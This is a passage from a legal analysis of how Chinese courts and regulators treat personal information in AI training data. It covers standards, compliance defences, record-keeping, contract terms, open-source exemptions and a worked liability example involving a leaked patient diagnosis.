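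Courts have also used standards to settle details that statutes leave open. The PIPL requires a handler to respond promptly when someone asks to see their information, while GB/T 35273-2020 generally allows 30 days. In a case against the online retailer Vipshop, the court used the standard to decide how quickly the company had to respond, what a "user profile" was, and how much information the customer could consult. A developer that took four months to tell someone whether it had trained on their blog could expect a court to hold it to the same 30 days.

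But courts were inconsistent. In a case against the video company Douyin, one side relied on the same 30-day limit and the court didn't address it. In similar cases, some judges cited a standard and others did not, and some mentioned standards without identifying the relevant provision. Zhou Siyi and colleagues partly attribute the thin reasoning to simplified procedure, which courts used in 68% of the cases.

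The paper also concludes, from the small number of higher-court cases, that higher courts are less inclined to cite standards. The figures don't really support this, because most civil lawsuits in China start in basic-level courts and many never go further. One would expect the same distribution whatever judges thought of standards.

A standard carries more weight if the company has promised to follow it. According to the study, a recommended standard can bind the parties to a contract that adopts it, and a company must follow one if it has publicly declared that it complies. In a tort claim without such a promise, a recommended standard normally binds the company only if the law incorporates it. If Lin's provider had advertised that it met the training data standard, she could rely on that statement. Otherwise she could use the standard only to help show what a careful provider would have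 done.

GB/T 45652-2025 took effect after the study's period, so the sample can't show how judges will use it. They will probably treat it as the Tianjin court treated the older standard. It could be especially useful for Article 6 questions that are hard for a judge to assess alone, such as whether a developer could have masked identifying details without damaging the model.

### Is compliance a defence?

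Zhang Xinbao argues that regulators should take the lead in protecting personal information in training data. Under his proposal, a provider that causes harm could show it was not at fault by proving that it met the regulators' requirements.

This defence has some appeal. A provider has to file its algorithm, assess its security and follow detailed rules before it can offer a public service. If it does all this and a court still finds it careless, it may reasonably ask what else it should have done. Regulators also see many companies and employ technical specialists, while a judge may see one AI case a year. The defence would give providers some certainty under the PIPL's presumption of fault, which is otherwise hard to rebut for something as complicated as a language model.

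The main objection is that regulators often haven't checked what the claimant is complaining about. A security assessment may test whether a chatbot produces banned content, but no inspector goes through the training data to find out whether Lin agreed to the use of her conversations, so passing the assessment doesn't show that she did. Rules also go out of date quickly. If a provider discovers a new way to extract phone numbers from its model, it can't safely ignore the problem just because the current standard doesn't mention it.

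Compliance with a rule is a much stronger defence when the rule addresses the exact risk that caused the harm. Suppose a developer masks phone numbers using the methods a national standard recommends, tests the result, and misses one number written in words. Its compliance is good evidence that it took reasonable care. A court that still found it at fault would have to identify a practical precaution that would probably have caught that number.

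Article 3 of the Opinions makes preventive measures one factor in judging fault. It doesn't make regulatory approval decisive, and the Opinions don't adopt Zhang's proposal. According to 人民法院报, the SPC's adjudication committee insisted that companies can't take the profits without also taking responsibility. Courts will therefore probably treat compliance as evidence of care, and give it more weight when the rule closely addresses the harm in the case.

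Even if a court accepted Zhang's defence in full, the defence would protect a provider only from paying damages. Lin could still ask the court to stop the training, because that remedy doesn't require fault. Complying with security rules also doesn't replace a lawful ground for processing, so a provider still needs Lin's consent to train on her conversations even if it encrypts them perfectly.

Chinese pollution law shows that a company can meet a regulator's standards and still owe compensation to the people it harms. In a 2015 interpretation, the SPC said that polluters could not escape liability by proving that they had met official discharge limits. The comparison with data disputes is limited, because liability for pollution doesn't depend on fault.

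### Do stricter rules narrow what the Opinions allow?

The rule on companion chatbots doesn't conflict with Article 6 of the Opinions, because Lin's conversations were never public. Under this stricter rule, her provider needs separate consent, so it can't rely on an opt-out switch, as the provider of a general chatbot might. A user who leaves a switch alone hasn't specifically consented to anything.

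Both rules could apply if Lin posted screenshots of her conversations on a public forum. Another developer could then argue that Article 6 lets it train on the screenshots, though their sensitivity would count against that argument. Her own provider would be in a different position if it used the logs on its servers, because she made only the screenshots public, not the full logs.

The Network Data Security Regulations have a more direct effect on scraping. Article 24 of the Regulations requires a developer to delete or anonymise personal information that its crawler collected unnecessarily, whereas Article 6 doesn't specify what to do with it. Suppose a crawler gathers local news for a language model and also collects readers' phone numbers from the comments. A developer that leaves the numbers in the training set will struggle to argue that it stayed within a reasonable scope, and the judge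 can cite the Regulations directly.

The CAC's power to narrow the exemption has limits. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department can't reduce people's rights or add to their duties without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Article 62 of the PIPL provides some basis, because it directs the CAC to coordinate special rules on sensitive personal information and on new technologies such as AI. A rule requiring separate consent for intimate conversations falls easily within that power, but one requiring consent for *all* public information would be much harder to justify, because it would cancel an exemption that the legislature put in the PIPL.

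Standards can't remove the exemption either, but they can influence what judges consider reasonable. For example, a developer that ignored a site's robots.txt file would have to explain why it thought the collection was reasonable when the February 2024 technical document advised against it.

Conduct that is lawful towards an individual can therefore still lead to a fine. If a developer trains on harmless public profiles within a reasonable scope but stores them on an unprotected server, the people concerned may have no claim over the training. The CAC can still penalise the developer for poor security, even if no one has stolen the data.

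### Coordination between courts and regulators

The last part of the Opinions calls for courts to work more closely with other bodies. Zhao lists cyberspace regulators, the police, procuratorates and market regulators, and says the aim is a system that combines industry self-regulation, administrative supervision and judicial protection. 人民法院报 adds that courts are to work with industry regulators, mediators and experts to settle disputes early. Higher courts can also take over cases that involve major interests or could establish a rule, and an obvious candidate would be a first lawsuit over whether a general-purpose model needs consent to train on millions of public profiles.

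The Opinions leave the practical arrangements fairly open, but an existing scheme in Yantai, a city in Shandong, shows one way courts and regulators can cooperate. Susan Finder describes it on her blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor. The city's intermediate court gives the local market regulator past cases on fining companies. The regulator checks its own practice against them, the court gives feedback and suggestions, and the regulator makes corrections. Some of the cases deal with heavy fines on private businesses for minor violations.

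Under a similar arrangement for AI, a court that received 30 complaints about one chatbot's use of medical conversations could alert the CAC, which can inspect the provider's records. The CAC could explain to judges what a security assessment covers, so that they give a company's certificate the right weight. Companies would also benefit if courts and regulators gave "reasonable scope" the same meaning.

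However, close cooperation can make a court less independent. A developer fined by the CAC can challenge the fine in court, but it may doubt that it will get a fair hearing if judges and officials have already agreed on how to interpret the rule. Finder cites the administrative law scholar Ma Chao, who warns that this kind of collaboration lacks comprehensive procedural rules and outside oversight and raises concerns about judicial neutrality. Yantai's scheme apparently doesn't involve the public or businesses. If courts and the CAC discuss training data in the same way, neither the developers nor the people whose data is in the datasets will be there to object.

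## What should an AI company record, build and put in its contracts?

Chinese law requires an AI company to assess the impact of risky processing in advance, agree certain terms with contractors and partners, and give people a way to make requests. The Opinions don't require any particular record, but a company without records will struggle to answer the questions judges ask under them. Lawyers also recommend warranties, audit rights and indemnities, which affect how companies share a loss among themselves but can't take away an individual's claim.

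### What is law and what is advice

The Opinions are addressed to judges, so they contain no compliance checklist. 人民法院报 reports that the drafters hoped clearer rules on responsibility would lead companies to strengthen their internal risk controls. Zhao expects that how a company manages training data, keeps technical records and answers complaints may later affect whether a court holds it liable. These are good reasons to keep records, but failing to keep them does not breach the Opinions.

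The binding duties come from the PIPL and regulations. The 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, require providers to use data and base models from lawful sources (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Intellectual Property 2026*). A company that fine-tunes someone else's model therefore has to check both its own data and where the model came from.

*The "Hidden Reefs" of Data Compliance* (May 2026), a guide from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (XJTLU), recommends different checks for data that a company collects itself, takes from open-source collections, buys, or receives from users. That is a sensible way to organise the work. But the guide, which predates the Opinions, also advises developers to get consent for ordinary personal information that they scrape from public pages. Article 6 of the Opinions is more lenient, and few developers could follow that advice anyway.

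The table shows which records the law requires and how each could help in court.

| Record | Legal status | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source, collection date and public status of each dataset | No general duty to keep a register, but providers must explain their data sources to inspectors | Was the information lawfully public when the developer collected it? |
| Reason for using each category of data | Part of the impact assessment, where the PIPL requires one | Did the developer stay within a reasonable scope? |
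| Filtering of sensitive data, with test results | The PIPL requires security measures but not this record | Did the developer take proper care? |
| Refusals, with dates | The PIPL requires a request channel and reasons for any rejection; a dated log is good practice | Had the person refused before training began? |
| Impact assessment | Compulsory in the cases that PIPL Article 55 lists | Did the company foresee the effect on individuals and try to reduce it? |
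| Data passed to contractors and other handlers | Compulsory under the Network Data Security Regulations | Who had the data, and for what purpose? |
| Notices about outputs, and the response | Public generative AI services need a complaints channel; a log is good practice | Did the provider act promptly? |

A useful record of a scraped page includes the web address, the date, whether the page opened without a login, the site's instructions to crawlers, and the platform's policy on AI training at the time. If a platform promised its users in March that it wouldn't allow training on their posts and dropped the promise in June, a developer that collected the posts in March can't rely on the June policy.

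Keeping a copy of every page would give a developer better evidence, but it would also store more personal information. The developer can instead keep a digital fingerprint of each page, a short code computed from the page's contents. If someone later produces an archived copy, the developer can use the fingerprint to check whether that copy matches the page it collected.

A claimant usually has three years to sue for compensation, counted from when she knew or should have known of the infringement and who was responsible. Under Article 995 of the Civil Code, there is no time limit on asking a court to stop a violation of personality rights. Companies therefore have good reason to keep source records for as long as the model is in use and for at least three years afterwards. The PIPL requires handlers to keep personal information no longer than necessary, so these records should describe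 sources and avoid details about individuals where possible.

A developer can use the same files to meet its duty of disclosure in copyright cases, so one that prepares for copyright claims will already have much of what it needs to answer a personal data claim. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the disclosure duty was the most significant advance in the intellectual property rules because it lets courts look inside the "black box".

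### Impact assessments

Under Article 55 of the PIPL, a handler must assess the impact in advance and record the processing if it:

- processes sensitive personal information;
- uses personal information for automated decisions;
- entrusts personal information to a contractor, provides it to another handler or publishes it;
- sends personal information abroad;
- does anything else that has a significant impact on individuals.

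The list doesn't mention training a model or scraping public pages. A developer that trains only on the names and publications of university staff could argue it needs no assessment. But a crawl of the open web is bound to collect information about people's illnesses and religious beliefs, so the developer of a large general-purpose model should assume it needs one. A hospital that sends patients' questions to a chatbot company's servers needs an assessment both because it is processing health information and because it is entrusting that information to a contractor.

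Article 56 requires the assessment to cover whether the purpose and method are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how the processing will affect individuals and their security, and whether the safeguards are lawful, effective and proportionate to the risk. The company must keep the report and the processing records for at least three years.

These questions overlap heavily with the reasonable-scope factors in Article 6 of the Opinions, so a good assessment also serves as a draft of the developer's defence. It needs evidence, because an unexplained "low" risk rating will do little to rebut the presumption of fault. For example, the developer of a customer-service model might record that testers sent it 5,000 prompts and got 12 real phone numbers, that the team then masked phone numbers in the training data and retrained the model, and that a second test produced none.

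A frank assessment can also hurt a company in court, for example if staff had recorded the risk of a leak in it and managers launched the product anyway. But a vague assessment would give the company little evidence that it took care, and withholding an assessment could lead the court to accept the claimant's account of its contents. Recording the problem and what the company did about it is safer.

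### Refusals, filters and complaints

A developer should have separate forms for people who refuse to let their data be used for training and people who complain about an output, because only complaints about an output require evidence and the person's real identity. If the developer uses one form for both, it may demand an identity card from a blogger who only wants her website left out of training. To check that she runs the site, the developer could ask her to write from the email address published on it.

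The developer should then pass the refusal on to its contractors and keep a copy of the exclusion list it used for each training run. If the blogger refused on 3 May and training began on 10 May, that copy will show whether the developer excluded her pages.

Output filters can look for patterns, such as identity card numbers, or block statements about a particular person. Keeping a list of blocked statements is also risky. If the provider of the chatbot that revealed Chen's bipolar disorder adds her name and diagnosis to a block list, it creates a new health record about her. It would be better to block any statement about her health without recording her diagnosis, and to limit the number of employees who can read the list.

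For each notice, the provider should log when the notice arrived, what the provider decided and changed, and whether the problem came back when staff tried reworded prompts. Article 15 of the 2023 measures on generative AI requires providers to publish their complaints procedure and response times. A provider that promises a reply within five working days and takes six weeks will struggle to persuade a judge that it acted promptly. Even five working days is a long time to leave someone's home address available, so meeting the published deadline isn't a complete defence.

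### Partners, contractors and buyers

The PIPL distinguishes three ways in which companies can handle the same personal information.

| | Joint handling, Article 20 | Entrusted processing, Article 21 | Transfer to another handler, Article 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides why and how | Both companies together | The client | Each company for its own processing |
| Example | Two hospitals and a developer pool scans and jointly plan a diagnostic model | A bank hires a cloud company to run its chatbot | A clinic gives records to an insurer for the insurer's own use |
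| Terms to agree | Each party's rights and duties | Purpose, duration, method, types of information, safeguards, and each party's rights and duties | Purpose, method, scope and security duties, under the Network Data Security Regulations |
| What individuals must receive | The usual notice, and a lawful ground for the processing | The usual notice; no separate consent merely because the client uses a contractor | The recipient's name and contact details, the purpose, method and types of information, and a request for separate consent, unless an exemption applies |
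| Main consequence | Joint liability for harm from the joint processing | The client must supervise; the contractor must follow the agreement | The recipient needs new consent to change the agreed purpose or method |

Joint handlers can divide the work however they like, but a patient can still make a request to any of them. Even if the developer in the example agreed to answer deletion requests, a hospital that receives one from a patient can't refuse to deal with it because of that agreement.

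A contractor needs the client's permission to subcontract. When the contract ends or is found invalid, the contractor must return or delete the personal information and may not keep any. Article 59 also requires the contractor to protect the information and help the client meet its duties under the PIPL.

Article 23 doesn't itself require a written contract between the companies. But under Article 12 of the Network Data Security Regulations, a company that provides personal information to another handler, or entrusts it to one, must set the terms by contract or similar means, supervise how the recipient carries them out, and keep records for at least three years.

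The companies' conduct matters more than the title of their agreement. A company that the agreement calls a contractor can be liable as a handler if it trains its own model on the client's data, and it would then have to prove that it was not at fault.

These rules may become more detailed. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, published draft opinions on data rules for AI. 法治日报 reports that the 12 proposed measures cover relations between data handlers and their contractors, payment for data, controls on risks from AI companies' outputs, and responsibility when data changes hands. The draft was open for public comment, so companies should not treat it as law.

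### Terms that lawyers recommend

A seller's promise that its data is "lawful and compliant" gives a buyer little to check. A better warranty lists the sources and collection dates, confirms that the crawler did not bypass a login or other barrier, and explains how the seller dealt with refusals and sensitive information. XJTLU advises buyers to demand and review supporting documents. The cybersecurity standards committee's February 2024 technical document went further and advised against using purchased data if the seller couldn't supply commitments and proof of the data's source, quality and security. A buyer that skips these checks will find it harder to show that it was careful.

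The warranty should also cover claims by platforms. In *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, the Han Kun lawyers 叶志豪, 赵宇先 and 陆利锋 (2026) warn that mass scraping of public data without permission can be unfair competition if it effectively replaces the platform's service or free-rides on its data.

**Reuse for training.** The contract should specify whether the AI company may use the customer's prompts, uploaded files and corrected answers to train, fine-tune or test models, and whether those models will serve other customers. The customer should not accept a clause that lets the company use customer data "to improve the service". A clause that allows training can't replace the consent of the people whose data is in the customer's files.

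**Deletion on termination.** Article 21 already requires a contractor to return or delete personal information, but it doesn't mention models. A contract should therefore say that deletion covers the original files, search indexes, backups and any model the company fine-tuned on the data. Deletion is much easier if the developer planned for it. Developers can often put what a model learns from one customer into a small add-on file, leave the main model unchanged, and delete the add-on when the contract ends.

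A client has to supervise its contractor. An **audit clause** lets it do so, but negotiating the right to audit doesn't count as supervision if the client never uses it. The client rarely needs to see the whole training set. Logs, deletion records and test results are usually enough, and reviewing them exposes fewer people's information.

**Cooperation in litigation.** A hospital that buys a chatbot may have to prove that it wasn't at fault, using records that only the developer holds. The contract should require the developer to preserve relevant logs as soon as a complaint arrives and to hand them over by a fixed date. In *AI 纠纷解决（一）*, 赵宇先, 叶志豪 and 陆利锋 (2026) note that electronic evidence in AI disputes is easily lost. They welcome the revised Arbitration Law, in force since 1 March 2026. It lets parties to an arbitration seek orders to preserve evidence and orders to do or stop doing something,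 and it requires courts to deal with their applications promptly.

In an **indemnity**, one company promises to cover another's losses, for instance if people whose data is in a dataset sue. The clause should specify who runs the defence, who can agree to a settlement, and whether legal costs and the cost of retraining count as losses. The buyer can recover only what the seller is able to pay, and sellers usually want to cap the amount. Under Article 506 of the Civil Code, a clause can't excuse a party from liability for property loss that it caused intentionally or through gross negligence, so a cap might not protect a seller that lied about its sources.

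### Technology contracts, data use and open source in the Opinions

Part Three of the Opinions includes one article on the performance of technology contracts and another on the use of data. The SPC's announcement lists both among the rules for intellectual property disputes. In 法治日报, Sun Haoliang describes the data rules as part of an effort to extend copyright, trade secret and unfair competition law to the AI industry.

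Neither account mentions a duty to the individuals in a dataset. The SPC dealt with their information separately, in Article 6. The Opinions are guidance on existing law, so they couldn't create such a duty anyway. A company shouldn't assume that complying with the data-use article gives it a lawful ground under the PIPL, or that the article on technology contracts specifies which privacy clauses to include.

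Personal information can still affect a contract dispute under ordinary law. Suppose a hospital agrees to supply 50,000 patient records so that a developer can build a diagnostic model, then discovers that the patients' consent doesn't cover this. Under Article 580 of the Civil Code, a court won't order a party to do something legally impossible, so the developer can't force the hospital to hand over the records. The hospital may still have to compensate the developer for failing to supply them.

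The open-source article covers developers and providers of open-source software, including those who later build on it. In deciding whether they are liable, courts are to consider the type of licence, its limits on users, the safety and compliance measures, and how much the developer disclosed. They should then grant an appropriate exemption. If someone provides code modules for free and publishes explanations of their functions and risks, the court *may* excuse that provider entirely when another person's use causes an infringement.

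Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, told 光明网 in *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (2026) that the article in substance recognises the legal effect of open-source licences. But a licence is an agreement between the developer and the people who use the code, so someone whose photograph is in an open-source dataset has not accepted its terms.

The article's reach into personal data is therefore limited. If someone publishes a free web crawler with a clear warning about scraping personal information, and another company uses it to collect medical posts, the publisher has a good argument for the exemption. The word "infringement" is broad enough to cover this misuse, although the article's place among the intellectual property rules counts against that reading. Someone who publishes a dataset of medical posts does not have the same argument, because a dataset is not a code module and publishing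 it is itself processing under the PIPL.

Developers who release model weights can also cite Article 2, which applies to the whole document and directs courts to consider the differences between open-source and closed models when dividing responsibility. A judge could take into account a developer's lack of control over a downloaded model without exempting the developer completely.

### An example from supplier to patient

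A supplier scrapes a professional networking site and a forum for people with hepatitis B. It matches the forum's nicknames to real names and sells two million combined profiles to a developer. The developer trains a medical chatbot on them, and a hospital puts the chatbot on its website. When a visitor asks whether people with hepatitis B can work in kitchens, the chatbot names a chef called Tang, the restaurant where she works and the medicine she takes.

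Tang is a patient at the hospital, so she suspects that it leaked her file. If the chatbot had access to patient records and took the answer from them, the hospital is the obvious defendant, because Article 1226 of the Civil Code makes hospitals liable for disclosing patients' private information and the supplier may have had no part in the leak. But the hospital's logs might instead show no such access, and the developer might find the same details in the dataset it bought.

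The supplier then has the weakest defence. Tang's posts were public, but nothing public connected her nickname to her name. The supplier made that connection, so the exemption for public personal information is unlikely to help it. It needed her separate consent to process and sell information about her health. It must pay damages unless it proves it was not at fault, and it could also be prosecuted because of the number of health records involved.

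Article 6 is unlikely to protect the developer either, because nobody had lawfully made the combined profile public. The developer also has to prove that it was not at fault. It has a reasonable case if it examined the supplier's evidence, searched for names next to diagnoses and tested whether the model would reveal them. If it relied on a one-line warranty, the judge will probably ask why it didn't question how two million forum users had been linked to real names.

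The hospital is the developer's customer, but it offers the chatbot to the public, so a court could treat it as a provider. It would then normally become liable for the answer if it failed to act promptly after Tang's notice. Tang could also argue that the hospital is a handler because it chose to use the chatbot to answer medical questions, and that it therefore has to disprove fault. The hospital would reply that it didn't choose the training data and didn't know she was in it. This argument is plausible for the first answer but would not excuse leaving the chatbot online for a month after she complained. It would also be much weaker if the hospital had switched off the developer's privacy filter for blocking too many answers.

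Suppose the court awards Tang 60,000 yuan and attributes 50% of the harm to the supplier, 30% to the developer and 20% to the hospital. If they acted separately and their conduct combined to cause the harm, Article 1172 of the Civil Code makes each liable for its own share, so they owe 30,000, 18,000 and 12,000 yuan respectively. If the supplier has disappeared, Tang cannot collect its 30,000 yuan.

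If the court holds all three jointly liable, she can collect the full 60,000 yuan from the hospital, which can then try to recover 48,000 from the others. The hospital seems unlikely to be held jointly liable, because it made its decision long after the sale. Joint liability is more likely for the supplier and the developer if the developer ordered the matching, because they would then have planned the processing together.

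A judge might borrow from copyright rules to set each party's share of responsibility. According to 刘, Li Jian told reporters that responsibility should match a party's control and duty of care, and that relevant factors include who supplied the model's training data and who profited.

The companies can then use their contracts to move the loss between them.

| Company that paid | Possible source of recovery | Likely obstacle |
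|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The developer, under a warranty or indemnity in the chatbot contract | The hospital switched off the filter or ignored Tang's notice |
| Hospital | The supplier, if the court held them jointly liable | They have no contract with each other |
| Developer | The supplier, under the data warranty or indemnity | The supplier has no money, or the developer knew how it had made the profiles |
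| Supplier | Usually nobody | It created the problem |

The developer's claim may also fail because the sale was unlawful. A court can declare a contract void if it breaks a mandatory legal rule or offends public order, and a sale of unlawfully obtained health profiles could well be void on those grounds. The indemnity would probably be void too. The court would then divide the loss according to fault under Article 157 of the Civil Code, and a developer that did not ask how the data was obtained could have to bear part of it.

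These arrangements don't affect what Tang can claim. Under Article 465 of the Civil Code, a contract normally binds only the parties to it, and she did not sign the supplier's contract or the developer's. An arbitration clause between the hospital and the developer doesn't stop her from going to court. If the hospital's contract makes the developer responsible for all privacy complaints, she can still sue the hospital, which then has to recover any money it pays her from the developer.

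The terms of use that Tang accepted when she registered as a patient shouldn't help the hospital much, even if they exclude liability for the chatbot's mistakes. Article 497 of the Civil Code invalidates standard terms that unreasonably exclude the liability of the party that wrote them, and under Article 992 nobody can give up a personality right such as privacy. But Tang can settle her claim for compensation once she knows what happened.
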